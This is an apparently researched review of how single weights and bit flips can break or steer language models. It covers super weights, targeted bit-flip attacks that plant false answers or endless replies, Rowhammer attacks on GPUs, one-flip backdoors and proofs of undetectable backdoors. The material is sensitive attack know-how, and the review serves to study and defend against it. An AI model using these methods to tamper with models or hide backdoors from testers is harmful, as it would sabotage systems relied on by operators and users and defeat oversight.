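Averaging ten tokens with equal weight shrinks a typical deviation from the mean to about a third of its single-token size. Real attention weights tokens unequally, but in Llama2-7B the spread still drops sharply after the first position, even when the text consists of random tokens.

The first token therefore reaches the feed-forward block as an outlier. Llama2-7B's super weight connects neuron 7,890 in that block to channel 2,533. This neuron has unusually large incoming weights and responds strongly only to the first token. The attention-sink paper does not cite Yu and colleagues, so the two teams apparently found the same weight independently.

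Apple's list doesn't explain the second massive channel in Llama2-7B, number 1,415. Su and colleagues found two super weights in LLaVA-V1.5-7B, an image-and-text model descended from Llama 2. Both start at input 7,890, and they lead to channels 2,533 and 1,415. The same neuron probably feeds both channels in Llama2-7B, in which case Apple's list omits one of the two links.

Two interventions support the first step of this chain. The token at index 10 became an attention sink when the researchers blocked it from attending to earlier tokens, so that it had nothing to average, and also when they exaggerated its deviation from the average vector. Lengthening the vector alone did not have this effect.

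This explains why the first token stands out, but not why training builds the amplifier out of one neuron and a few outgoing weights. Earlier work that Su and colleagues summarise suggests how an amplifier helps the model. The shares of attention must sum to one, so each part of the attention step must assign its attention somewhere, even when no token has useful information. In that case it learns to assign attention to a token that contributes almost nothing, and the massive activation marks that token. If this is right, the concentration results from training under a particular design, and a different design could avoid it.

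### Do super weights cause attention sinks?

Sun and colleagues had already linked massive activations to attention sinks in 2024, but Yu and colleagues reported that sinks persist after the deletion of super weights. They gave no figures. Su and colleagues did measure the effect, in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each of the $H$ attention heads (parallel units of the attention step) in a layer, they compared the attention on the first token before and after skipping the super experts:

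$$D_{\text{sink}} = 1 - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\text{attention after}}{\text{attention before}}$$

The loss was around 90% or more across the layers. Wesel deleted only single weights in Qwen3 and also saw attention on the first token fall. He concluded that the relationship depends on the architecture.

Differences in how much of the massive activation remains after each intervention may explain much of the disagreement. Skipping all three super experts in Qwen3 removed it completely. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B left a quarter of it, and in a model like Llama2-7B, deleting one link would leave the other massive channel in place. A super weight can help cause a sink even if deleting it is not enough to remove the sink.

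Su and colleagues think losing the sinks breaks the model, but Yu and colleagues' models failed with their sinks still present. Skipping an expert also removes everything else it computes, which may be what causes the failure. Restoring the massive activation as a fixed value while the experts stay switched off would help separate the two effects.

### A diffusion model that depends on one channel

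The models discussed so far write text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts from masked text and fills in the gaps over several passes. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared one such model, LLaDA-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has an almost identical architecture. In LLaDA-8B, the activation of a single channel, number 3,848, stays extremely large at every token through the first half of the layers and can be five times as large as the next outlier.

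Removing that channel cut LLaDA-8B's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to 0%. The model repeated the word "buy" when asked what 16 glasses would cost. Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy by only four points, to 79%.

Thousands of weights read from and write to a single channel, so evidence about channels does not establish whether LLaDA-8B has a super weight. The comparison may also overstate how robust Llama-3.1-8B is, because Conzelmann and colleagues appear to have ranked channels by their magnitude averaged over positions, which can miss a channel that spikes only at the first token.

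LLaDA-8B is nevertheless unusually tolerant of small errors. Storing its weights in 3 bits lowered its GSM8K score by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can evidently be extremely dependent on one channel and still have a lot of redundancy elsewhere. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their objective, and they attribute the pattern to the diffusion objective. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model built from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, kept a pattern much like Qwen's.

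### Other ways to rank weights

Methods for compressing models also identify super weights as important, but along with many other weights. AWQ, a quantization method, scales up important groups of weights before rounding them so that they lose less precision. Yu and colleagues found that it scaled up Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12. Another method, SqueezeLLM, stores the top 0.05% of outlier weights at full 16-bit precision. These always included the super weights, but in a model with seven billion parameters, 0.05% is about 3.5 million weights.

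How much the super activation matters also varies between models. Yu and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, exempting only the super activation. On WikiText-2, the exemption undid 84% of the rise in perplexity in OLMo-1B, but 14% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Llama2-7B. The last two figures come from differences of 0.01 in perplexity. Mistral-7B collapses when its super weight is removed, so a weight can be indispensable even when exempting its activation from rounding helps little.

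Developers often rank the experts in a mixture-of-experts model by how frequently the router uses them. With such a ranking, they could easily overlook an expert that mainly processes the first token of each text.

The weights whose deletion does the most harm also seem to be poor choices for further training. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 selected super weights and other outliers in OLMo-1B, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training the same number of random positions in the down projections raised it to 64.2%. They ran the random control only once, and the paper is unclear about whether they selected the outliers by size or by spikes, but the gap is large.

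### Very large and closed models

The deletion tests all require access to a model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot run them. Every result above comes from an openly available model. The developers of closed models could run the same search with little compute, but these results give no direct evidence about what they would find. Wesel is extrapolating from open models when he suggests that changing a single bit might be enough to break ChatGPT.

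The largest model in these experiments is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, from which Su and colleagues removed whole experts. The largest model tested for single critical weights is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has roughly a ninetieth of the parameters of Kimi K3. All four mixture-of-experts models that Su and colleagues tested had critical experts, so a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model may well have some too. It is much harder to predict whether such a model would also have a critical weight, because three of the four models that Wesel examined withstood the deletion of every candidate he found.

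## How few changed bits are enough to break a model?

The experiments described so far mostly test whether a model still works without a particular weight, but a saboteur can also flip one of the weight's stored bits. In most of the models researchers have searched, one well-chosen flip is enough to ruin the output, and the flips that do this outnumber the known super weights. Nearly all of these results come from software experiments in which researchers edit the weight directly, and causing the same flip on someone else's machine is much harder.

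### From a memory fault to a changed weight

A bit-flip attacker uses a copy of the model to work out which bit to change, then causes a fault in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Guo and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, assume that the attacker knows the architecture and every weight. That is realistic for an openly published model, but an attacker targeting a closed model would first have to obtain its weights.

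Attackers usually cause the fault with Rowhammer, an attack on DRAM, the working memory of computers and graphics processors (GPUs). DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells at least once every few tens of milliseconds. As Lin, Qu and Saileshwar explain in *GPUHammer* (2025), repeatedly activating one row drains charge from the rows beside it. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker only needs to be able to read memory next to the damaged row, and doesn't need permission to write to the row itself.

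Later refreshes preserve the wrong value. If the cell holds part of a weight, the model uses the altered weight for every user until someone reloads the unchanged file.

### Estimating the damage of a flip

Llama-3.1-8B has about 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, far too many to test one at a time. Attackers therefore rank the candidates with a quick estimate. Let $L$ be the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by roughly

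$$\Delta L \approx g\,\Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(\Delta w)^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss as the weight changes, and $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. One backward pass through the model gives $g$ for every weight, but $h$ takes much more computation, so many methods drop the second term and rank flips by the gradient times the size of the change.

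This works for small changes, and a damaging flip is seldom small. Suppose that $g$ is 0.001, $h$ is 40 and the flip changes the weight by 0.5. The first term predicts a rise in loss of 0.0005, which nobody would notice. The second term adds 5, which multiplies perplexity by about 150. (These figures are only an illustration.)

The error is worst where inputs are large. If a weight multiplies an input $M$ times larger than usual, its gradient tends to grow by a factor of $M$ but its curvature by $M^2$, as *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* also argues for super weights. The shortcut can therefore miss the weights that matter most. It can also overestimate the damage from a change. Llama-7B worked about as well as before when Yu and colleagues tripled its super weight, probably because normalisation absorbed most of the increase.

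A high score makes a bit worth testing, but flipping that bit alone often doesn't break the model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of flipping, one at a time, the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five selection methods. In Gemma-2-2B, 316 of the 320 flips left perplexity below 100, compared with 13.6 for the intact model. The test is demanding because not all five methods use gradients, and their designers meant them to pick bits that do harm together.

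### One flip in seven models

Guo and colleagues' method, SBFA, combines the quick estimate with a direct test. It computes gradients on 200 example questions and scores each weight by its gradient times the largest change one bit flip can make to its value. The new value must stay between the layer's smallest and largest existing weights. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.5 may become −0.5 but not 32,768. This limit keeps the altered weight from standing out and avoids the numerical errors that very large values cause.

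The method then tries the 100 highest-scoring flips on 100 test questions. It does not score any weight whose gradient is too small for it to reach the shortlist, which reduces the number of scores for Qwen3-14B from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The search took about 12 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B and 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B on a single GPU.

The table shows how many single bit flips were each enough to push accuracy below chance. The first number in each cell is for MMLU and the second for SST-2. In the last column, the attacker may also change the few parameters that an 8-bit model keeps in floating point.

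| Model | BF16 | INT8 weights only | INT8 model, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 | 62 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 / 15 | 2 / none | 3 / 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 | 4 / 13 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 / 7 | none / none | 22 / 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 6 |

A single bit flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 BF16 cases. When only INT8 weights could be attacked, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took three to seven. The count was exactly 2 in all six models where the INT8 attack on MMLU succeeded, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why it did not vary. Larger models were no safer than small ones in this sample, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

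Whether a model breaks depends far more on which bits are flipped than on how many. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen-1.8B still scored 94% on SST-2 after 500 of its sign bits were flipped. In the same model, SBFA found more than 70 flips that each broke the model on its own.

The experiments have several limits. Guo and colleagues made every flip in software, so the results don't measure how hard it would be to reach the model's memory. They report the best of three runs with different random seeds, which shows what a persistent attacker might achieve rather than what a typical attempt would. A hundred questions are enough to detect a fall from 68% to zero, but scores near the 25% threshold are uncertain by about four percentage points, so a few borderline flips may be misclassified.

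The numbers in the table are best read as lower bounds. Guo and colleagues tested only 100 candidates per search, chosen by a score that can miss important weights. They also considered only one bit of each weight and excluded any flip that would push a weight outside its layer's normal range. A saboteur who does not need to hide the changes has many more flips to choose from.

### What happens when the weakest matrix is off limits

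In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits lie in one matrix, the down projection of layer 1 (counting from zero). Llama2-7B's super weight is in the corresponding matrix. Guarding only this matrix, which holds about 59 million of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's eight billion weights, may not be enough to stop the attack.

Guo and colleagues tested this by leaving the whole matrix out of the search. They found 18 other single flips that brought accuracy close to zero, most of them in the down projection of layer 0. An attacker who could not change the weakest matrix could therefore have used another one. There may be more than 18 such flips, because the shortlist again had only 100 places. The test also covers only one model. In Gemma3-12B, the critical bits are elsewhere, mostly in layers 11 to 17.

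Models have more critical bits than super weights. Apple's search found between one and six super weights per model, while SBFA found at least 52 critical flips in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU alone. This is probably because deleting a weight can only remove its existing contribution, whereas flipping a bit can create a new one. The neuron that carries an enormous value in an early layer connects to every channel of the residual stream. Most of those connections are weak, so deleting them does little. But a flip that makes any one of them strong adds an enormous value to a channel where later layers do not normally receive one. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation, though it fits the positions of the bits they found.

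### Two hundred thousand random flips

Random bit flips are far less dangerous than targeted ones. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which proposes rotating a model's weights as a defence, measured how often random flips break an unprotected model. In the test, each bit of the INT8 weight matrices in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, had a 0.0003 chance of flipping. Perplexity, which is about 25 for the intact model, rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

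A rate of 0.0003 sounds low, but it produces a great many flips. The matrices and their scale factors take up 0.0794 GiB, or about 85.3 million bytes. That agrees with the model's design, in which 12 layers hold 84.9 million weights of one byte each and the scale factors account for the rest. (Embeddings make up most of the other 40 million parameters, and Liu and Chen left them alone.) The expected number of flips per trial is therefore

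$$84.9\text{ million} \times 8 \times 0.0003 \approx 204{,}000$$

About 25,000 of these bit flips hit the most significant bit of a weight, and each changes that weight by 128 steps of the scale. The model's perplexity still stayed below 100 in almost 95% of trials.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same rate.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials that failed | Worst perplexity |
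|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 204,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 858,718 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,335,297 | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15,542,041 | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15,660,334 | 34 of 1,000 | about 32,500 |

Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size and received about the same number of bit flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often. The exact ratio is unreliable because Llama-2-7B failed only once, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

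Liu and Chen tested whether the failures came from an accumulation of small errors by narrowing down which flips were responsible in some of the worst trials. In three models, they found that flipping a single bit was enough to break the model. It raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each altered weight multiplied one of the two largest inputs to its matrix. None of the three weights was in a down projection, where Apple's method searches for super weights.

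If every failure came from one such bit, the failure rate would give a rough count of them. For $K$ fatal bits, the chance that a trial hits at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0003)^K$$

Setting this to 5.2% gives about 180 fatal bits among the 680 million in OPT-125M's matrices. The same calculation gives about 115 fatal bits among 52 billion in Qwen2.5-7B, so one random flip would have roughly a 1 in 450 million chance of breaking it. These estimates are rough because some failures may need several flips together.

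The gradient-based search can miss single fatal bits that the random trials found. Liu and Chen ran a standard version of the search, which adds the most promising flip at each step, on eight models. It needed between 2 and 18 flips to push perplexity above 100, even in the three models where random trials had already found a single fatal bit.

These figures apply to integer weights, which have no exponent bits. At the same error rate in BF16, the errors in every trial would multiply thousands of OPT-125M's weights by $2^{128}$ and almost certainly break the model.

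### Weak points pass to related models

Bit flips chosen to damage a model on one task often damage it on others, so an attacker can reuse them. Guo and colleagues chose flips by their effect on MMLU, then ran the damaged models on other tests. In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to zero on SST-2 and on the GSM8K maths problems. On ARC-Easy it fell from 79% to 32% for Llama and from 83% to 41% for Qwen, which is still above chance.

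Critical bits also carry over to models built on the same base. Wang and colleagues looked for damaging bits in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They then flipped the same bit positions in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and each use one of those three as their language component. This represents an attacker who knows the base model but has never seen the final weights.

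With the most effective selection method, 62 of 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, and 62 or 63 did the same in each of the three models built on it. Only one of 64 flips halved Llama-2-7B's accuracy, while all 64 halved that of its descendants, but much of this difference comes from how accuracy was tested. Llama-2-7B scores 47.1% on the multiple-choice test, so even a fall to chance (25%) is a relative drop of only 47%. Its descendants were tested on open-ended questions about images, which have no such floor.

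Not every flip damages the derived models, because many of the selected bits were already harmless in the original. On Gemma-2-2B, only one of the five methods found any flips that halved accuracy. It found three, and five or six flips from the same list halved accuracy in the models built on Gemma. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's activations have milder outliers, but did not test this. They, too, only simulated the flips.

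Ordinary further training does not seem to remove the weak points. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to selected matrices, changed the magnitude of OLMo-1B's super weights by only 0.03% on average. This is limited evidence, because the fine-tuning adjusted only the attention matrices and left the down projections, where the known super weights lie, unchanged. The average also covers weights that Subramanian and colleagues appear to have picked by size, and large weights need not be critical. The transfer results from Wang and colleagues are better evidence, as is Apple's finding that super weights keep their positions in instruction-tuned models.

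### Flipping bits on a real GPU

Language models mostly run on GPUs, and until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer works on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues then produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found none on an RTX 3080 or an A100. By flipping the highest exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight, they lowered the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. This attack requires less precision than SBFA, because flipping that bit does severe damage in a great many weights.

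The attacker runs ordinary programs on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card. The attacker looks for memory cells that flip easily, then gets the victim's data stored in them. An outsider can't do this to a company that doesn't share its GPUs, unless the outsider can already run code on them.

Four more attacks followed in 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack with the earlier ones, all with error correction switched off.

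| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

GPUThor flips more bits than GDDRHammer and GPUHammer because it spends more of its memory accesses on the rows next to the target and fewer on the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in protection. The paper's headline figure of 500 to 23,500 times as many flips comes from comparing an A5000 with an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer.

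Even at GPUThor's rate, an attacker is unlikely to hit a chosen bit by chance. On the A6000, roughly one bit in 70,000 flipped. If the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sat at a fixed place in that memory, the chance that at least one of the 52 critical bits SBFA found for MMLU fell on a vulnerable cell would be about 1 in 1,300. The attacker therefore has to control where the weights are placed in memory, or settle for the cruder damage of flipping whichever exponent bits they can.

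*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, a preprint by Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), claims a much easier attack, which remotely flips a chosen bit of a language model in as little as 31.7 seconds, with 100% success, and lowers accuracy from 73.5% to zero. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the victim's machine. The preprint gives the attack frequency as 464.3 times per second. If that means row activations, it comes to about 30 between refreshes, whereas the GPUHammer paper cites bit-flip thresholds of 4,800 or more for several kinds of computer memory. Either the frequency refers to something else or the result needs another explanation, and it would be unwise to rely on the result until another team repeats it.

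Error-correcting memory, which NVIDIA recommends as the main defence, stops the simplest version of the attack. It stores extra check bits, apparently for every 16 bytes, so it can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but three may go undetected. On the four cards in the table, GPUThor caused 387 double flips and only two triple flips, so a saboteur who wants to change one weight without being detected would rarely succeed by hammering alone.

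A double flip still does harm, because the GPU stops all running programs and needs a reset. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused about one such failure per hour on the A6000, and they estimate one every 20 minutes on the A5000. Recovery in the cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so these failures can keep the service offline for much of the time, though they don't alter the model's answers.

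All the successful attacks in the table were on GDDR6 cards. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which companies use for the largest models, use a different kind of memory, HBM. No attack on these GPUs has been demonstrated, but they may also be vulnerable, because researchers have flipped bits in an older generation of HBM chips in the laboratory after about 20,000 activations.

Attackers no longer need to target particular weights, which may be the more serious development. The Hacker News (2026) describes how GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. The attacker's program can then read and write any GPU memory, and it can exploit bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole computer. GPUThor achieved a similar escalation on an A6000 with error correction switched on, partly because the GPU keeps using corrupted data for about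 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip. An attacker with that much control can overwrite as many weights as they like, so the minimum number of bit flips needed to break the model hardly matters.

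## Can a small change redirect a model without being noticed?

Users notice at once when a model answers every question with gibberish, and its operator can then reload the weights. A saboteur may do more harm by steering the model, which means changing what it does in some situations while it works normally in the rest. Changing a few weights can be enough for this too, but they seem to be mostly different weights from the ones that break a model. Steering requires weights that matter in only a few situations, whereas damaging a super weight affects the model's output on nearly every text.

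### Training only the selected weights

Developers normally steer a model by training it further. If critical weights were also useful for steering, training only those weights should work well. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* tests this on two OLMo models. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights on ARC-Easy and froze the rest.

| Weights trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
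|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| 100 selected | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| 4,096 selected | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 selected and their neighbours (about 36,900) | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| 4,096 random, in the down projections | 64.18% | not tested |
| Low-rank add-on to the attention matrices | 66.88% | 77.3% |
| Low-rank add-on to the down projections | 68.77% | not tested |

Training as few as 100 selected weights was enough to bring both models' scores down to chance. In OLMo-7B, this lowered the score more than deleting two super weights, which left it at 60.5%.

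The random control's gain of 3.5 points over the untrained model is uncertain because the control used only one seed. The low-rank method scored 66.88% in one of the paper's tables and averaged 62.90% over ten seeds in another, so results can evidently shift by several points between runs or set-ups.

The paper gives two accounts of how it selected the weights, one by size and the other by activation spikes. Spikes alone can't explain the selection, because only 58 positions in OLMo-1B ever produced a leading spike, so even the smallest trained set must include other weights. The experiment therefore shows that training a set of outlier weights failed, but it is weaker evidence about super weights in particular.

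The paper attributes the collapse to a feedback loop, in which a large weight produces a large activation, a large gradient and then a large update. But it also argues, in an appendix, that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, shrinks the updates at these positions. The step size may be a simpler explanation. This optimiser tends to move every trained weight by a similar amount, and the same step changes the output far more if the weight multiplies an enormous input. A lower learning rate, which makes the steps smaller, might have prevented the collapse, but the paper reports only one rate.

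The low-rank results matter more for tampering. The add-on to the attention matrices changed how OLMo-1B answered questions while leaving its known super weights untouched. Subramanian and colleagues also cite work by Morris and colleagues (2026) in which training only 13 numbers made a model better at mathematics, though each number adjusted every position in a matrix at once.

### False answers to chosen questions

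Bit flips can also steer a model. In *TFL* (February 2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, who also developed the single-flip attack SBFA, made three language models give false answers to two questions: who was the first US president, and which mountain is the world's highest. This took between 3 and 14 flips. Qwen3-8B, for example, named William Henry Harrison (the ninth president) and Mount Chimborazo.

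The table gives results for the 8-bit versions. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The last column shows how the same models scored after an earlier attack that had a different aim and flipped 50 bits.

| Model | Flips | GSM8K maths after | TriviaQA after | TriviaQA after the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 65% | 36% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 81% | 48% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 65% | 52% | 71% |

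The paper claims that unrelated answers get little or no worse, but it gives no scores for the intact models. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the intact models presumably score at least as high as they did after the earlier attack. If so, the targeted flips lowered each model's score by about 20 points or more. An operator who had recorded the original scores would notice the drop, though a user might not.

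The number of flips depends on how probable the false answer already is under the model. Making Qwen3-8B answer "Harrison" took one flip, while the unrelated name "Sakiko" took eight. The intact model gave the tokens of "Harrison" an average probability of about 1 in 1,800, and those of "Sakiko" about 1 in 5 million. Forcing unrelated answers to both questions took 32 flips and lowered the maths score to 60%.

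All the flips in the table are in the output layer, the final matrix that turns the model's last vector into a score for every token. Each row produces one token's score, so a flip there mainly changes how likely that token is. A flip in an early layer can disturb every layer after it. When Guo and colleagues let the search use any layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four flips produced the false answers but also damaged the model so badly that its maths score fell to zero.

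Protecting the output layer helps only a little. When the attack couldn't alter that layer, it needed 17 bit flips instead of 4 on the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B, and 5 instead of 3 on the 16-bit version.

Guo and colleagues tested only two questions, so it is hard to say how well the method would work on others. They also report using Rowhammer to flip bits on a machine with 8 GB of older DDR3 memory. A 16-bit copy of any of the three models would not fit in that much memory, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work on a real server.

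### Replies that do not stop

Another kind of steering leaves the answer mostly intact but keeps the model writing after it. In mixture-of-experts models, some experts are much more active when the model is about to end its reply. Lin and colleagues' Groundhog attack (August 2026) flips bits in the router so that it stops selecting these experts. The attack uses three flips per expert, or 6 flips for the smallest attack on Mixtral and 111 for the largest.

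The table shows two tasks with very short answers: SST-2 and AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item.

| Model | Experts targeted | AG News length | AG News accuracy | SST-2 length | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 | 3 times | 84% → 84% | 2 times | 81% → 89% |
| Mixtral | 37 | 26 times | 84% → 80% | 51 times | 81% → 92% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 6 times | 86% → 80% | 1.4 times | 86% → 83% |
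| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 7 times | 80% → 79% | 6 times | 94% → 88% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 385 times | 81% → 38% | 874 times | 92% → 2% |

Mixtral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-OSS kept most of their accuracy, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not, so the attack came closer to breaking that model than to redirecting it. Measuring accuracy on short answers also misses some damage. The heavier attack on Mixtral lowered its score for summarising conversations from 0.36 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

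Lin and colleagues call the loops infinite, but they stopped every reply at 1,024 tokens. The largest multiples occurred because the original answers were only one or two tokens long. They made the flips in software.

A reader would notice a reply that repeats itself for pages. An accuracy test that checks only for the right label might fail to detect the repetition, as might a program that calls the model automatically and incurs charges for each token. Whether a change goes unnoticed therefore depends on what the operator measures. Limiting reply length would cap the cost, and tracking average length would probably expose the larger attacks.

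### One flip in an image classifier

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has prepared, such as photographs that contain a particular pattern. Earlier methods that planted backdoors by flipping bits had to flip several at once. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one flip in image classifiers that store their weights at full precision. The security site CISO2CISO quotes the paper as finding that, across four image collections, the prepared images fooled the classifiers 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip attack on quantized models.

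A 0.06% loss is 6 images in 10,000, which few operators would investigate. These figures don't directly apply to language models, because an image classifier only has to pick one label from a fixed list. The nearest result for a language model is the single flip that made Qwen3-8B name Harrison in answer to a question anyone might ask.

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that a model's refusal of harmful requests can also depend on very few components.

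### Why passing a test proves little

An operator who suspects tampering might test the model on many questions. If a change affects a fraction $p$ of questions and the operator asks $n$ at random, the chance of missing it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A test of 10,000 random questions has a 99% chance of missing a change that affects one question in a million. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some backdoors, choosing the questions cleverly does not help.

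Their theorem is about someone who trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any input slightly so that the classifier's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $D$ can tell the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained one $h$:

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\approx 0$$

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the customer can see.

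In the black-box version, the customer can only send inputs and read outputs. The trainer builds in a check for digital signatures, short codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the hidden mechanism sets the answer. Otherwise, the classifier works normally. A customer who wants to trigger the backdoor has to forge a signature.

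This works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. Even a customer who reads the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, so an inspector might spot it in the network.

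The white-box version is stronger, because the customer also sees every weight and the training data. It covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, such as

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest one draws each $g_i$ so that adding a secret vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the secret vector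 by subtraction.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof does not apply to the bit-flip attacks above. It assumes that the attacker trained the model or supplied the random numbers, and nobody has shown that a few bit flips can produce a backdoor with such guarantees. It also assumes that the customer has nothing to compare the model with. A developer who holds a trusted copy of the weights can detect any change to the file by comparing hashes, however well the altered model behaves.

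No one has proved the white-box result for an ordinary language model. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the original proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, but training changes the weights in every layer of a transformer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical cryptographic technique that rewrites a program to hide how it works.

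Backdoors that black-box testing cannot detect have come closer to language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes work by Draguns and colleagues, who built a backdoor into a transformer that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. An inspector may still be able to tell that the model contains something hidden. But someone who can only query the model cannot certify that it is free of backdoors, because it could pass every test they have time to run and still contain one.

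Goldwasser and colleagues showed that trying to remove an undetected backdoor by further training can also fail. Any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every measure of error. Training by gradient descent then changes nothing. They left open whether the white-box backdoors can also survive training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

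The 2022 paper considers two other defences. A customer could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, but would also have to make sure that the random numbers were generated honestly. Or the customer could run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. This removes the backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers to all the inputs around a chosen one, so that there are no correct answers to average.

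They propose a different defence, which never shows the model the suspicious input. Suppose that a program for addition gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, choose a random number $u$ and use

$$x+y=(x+u)+(y-u)$$

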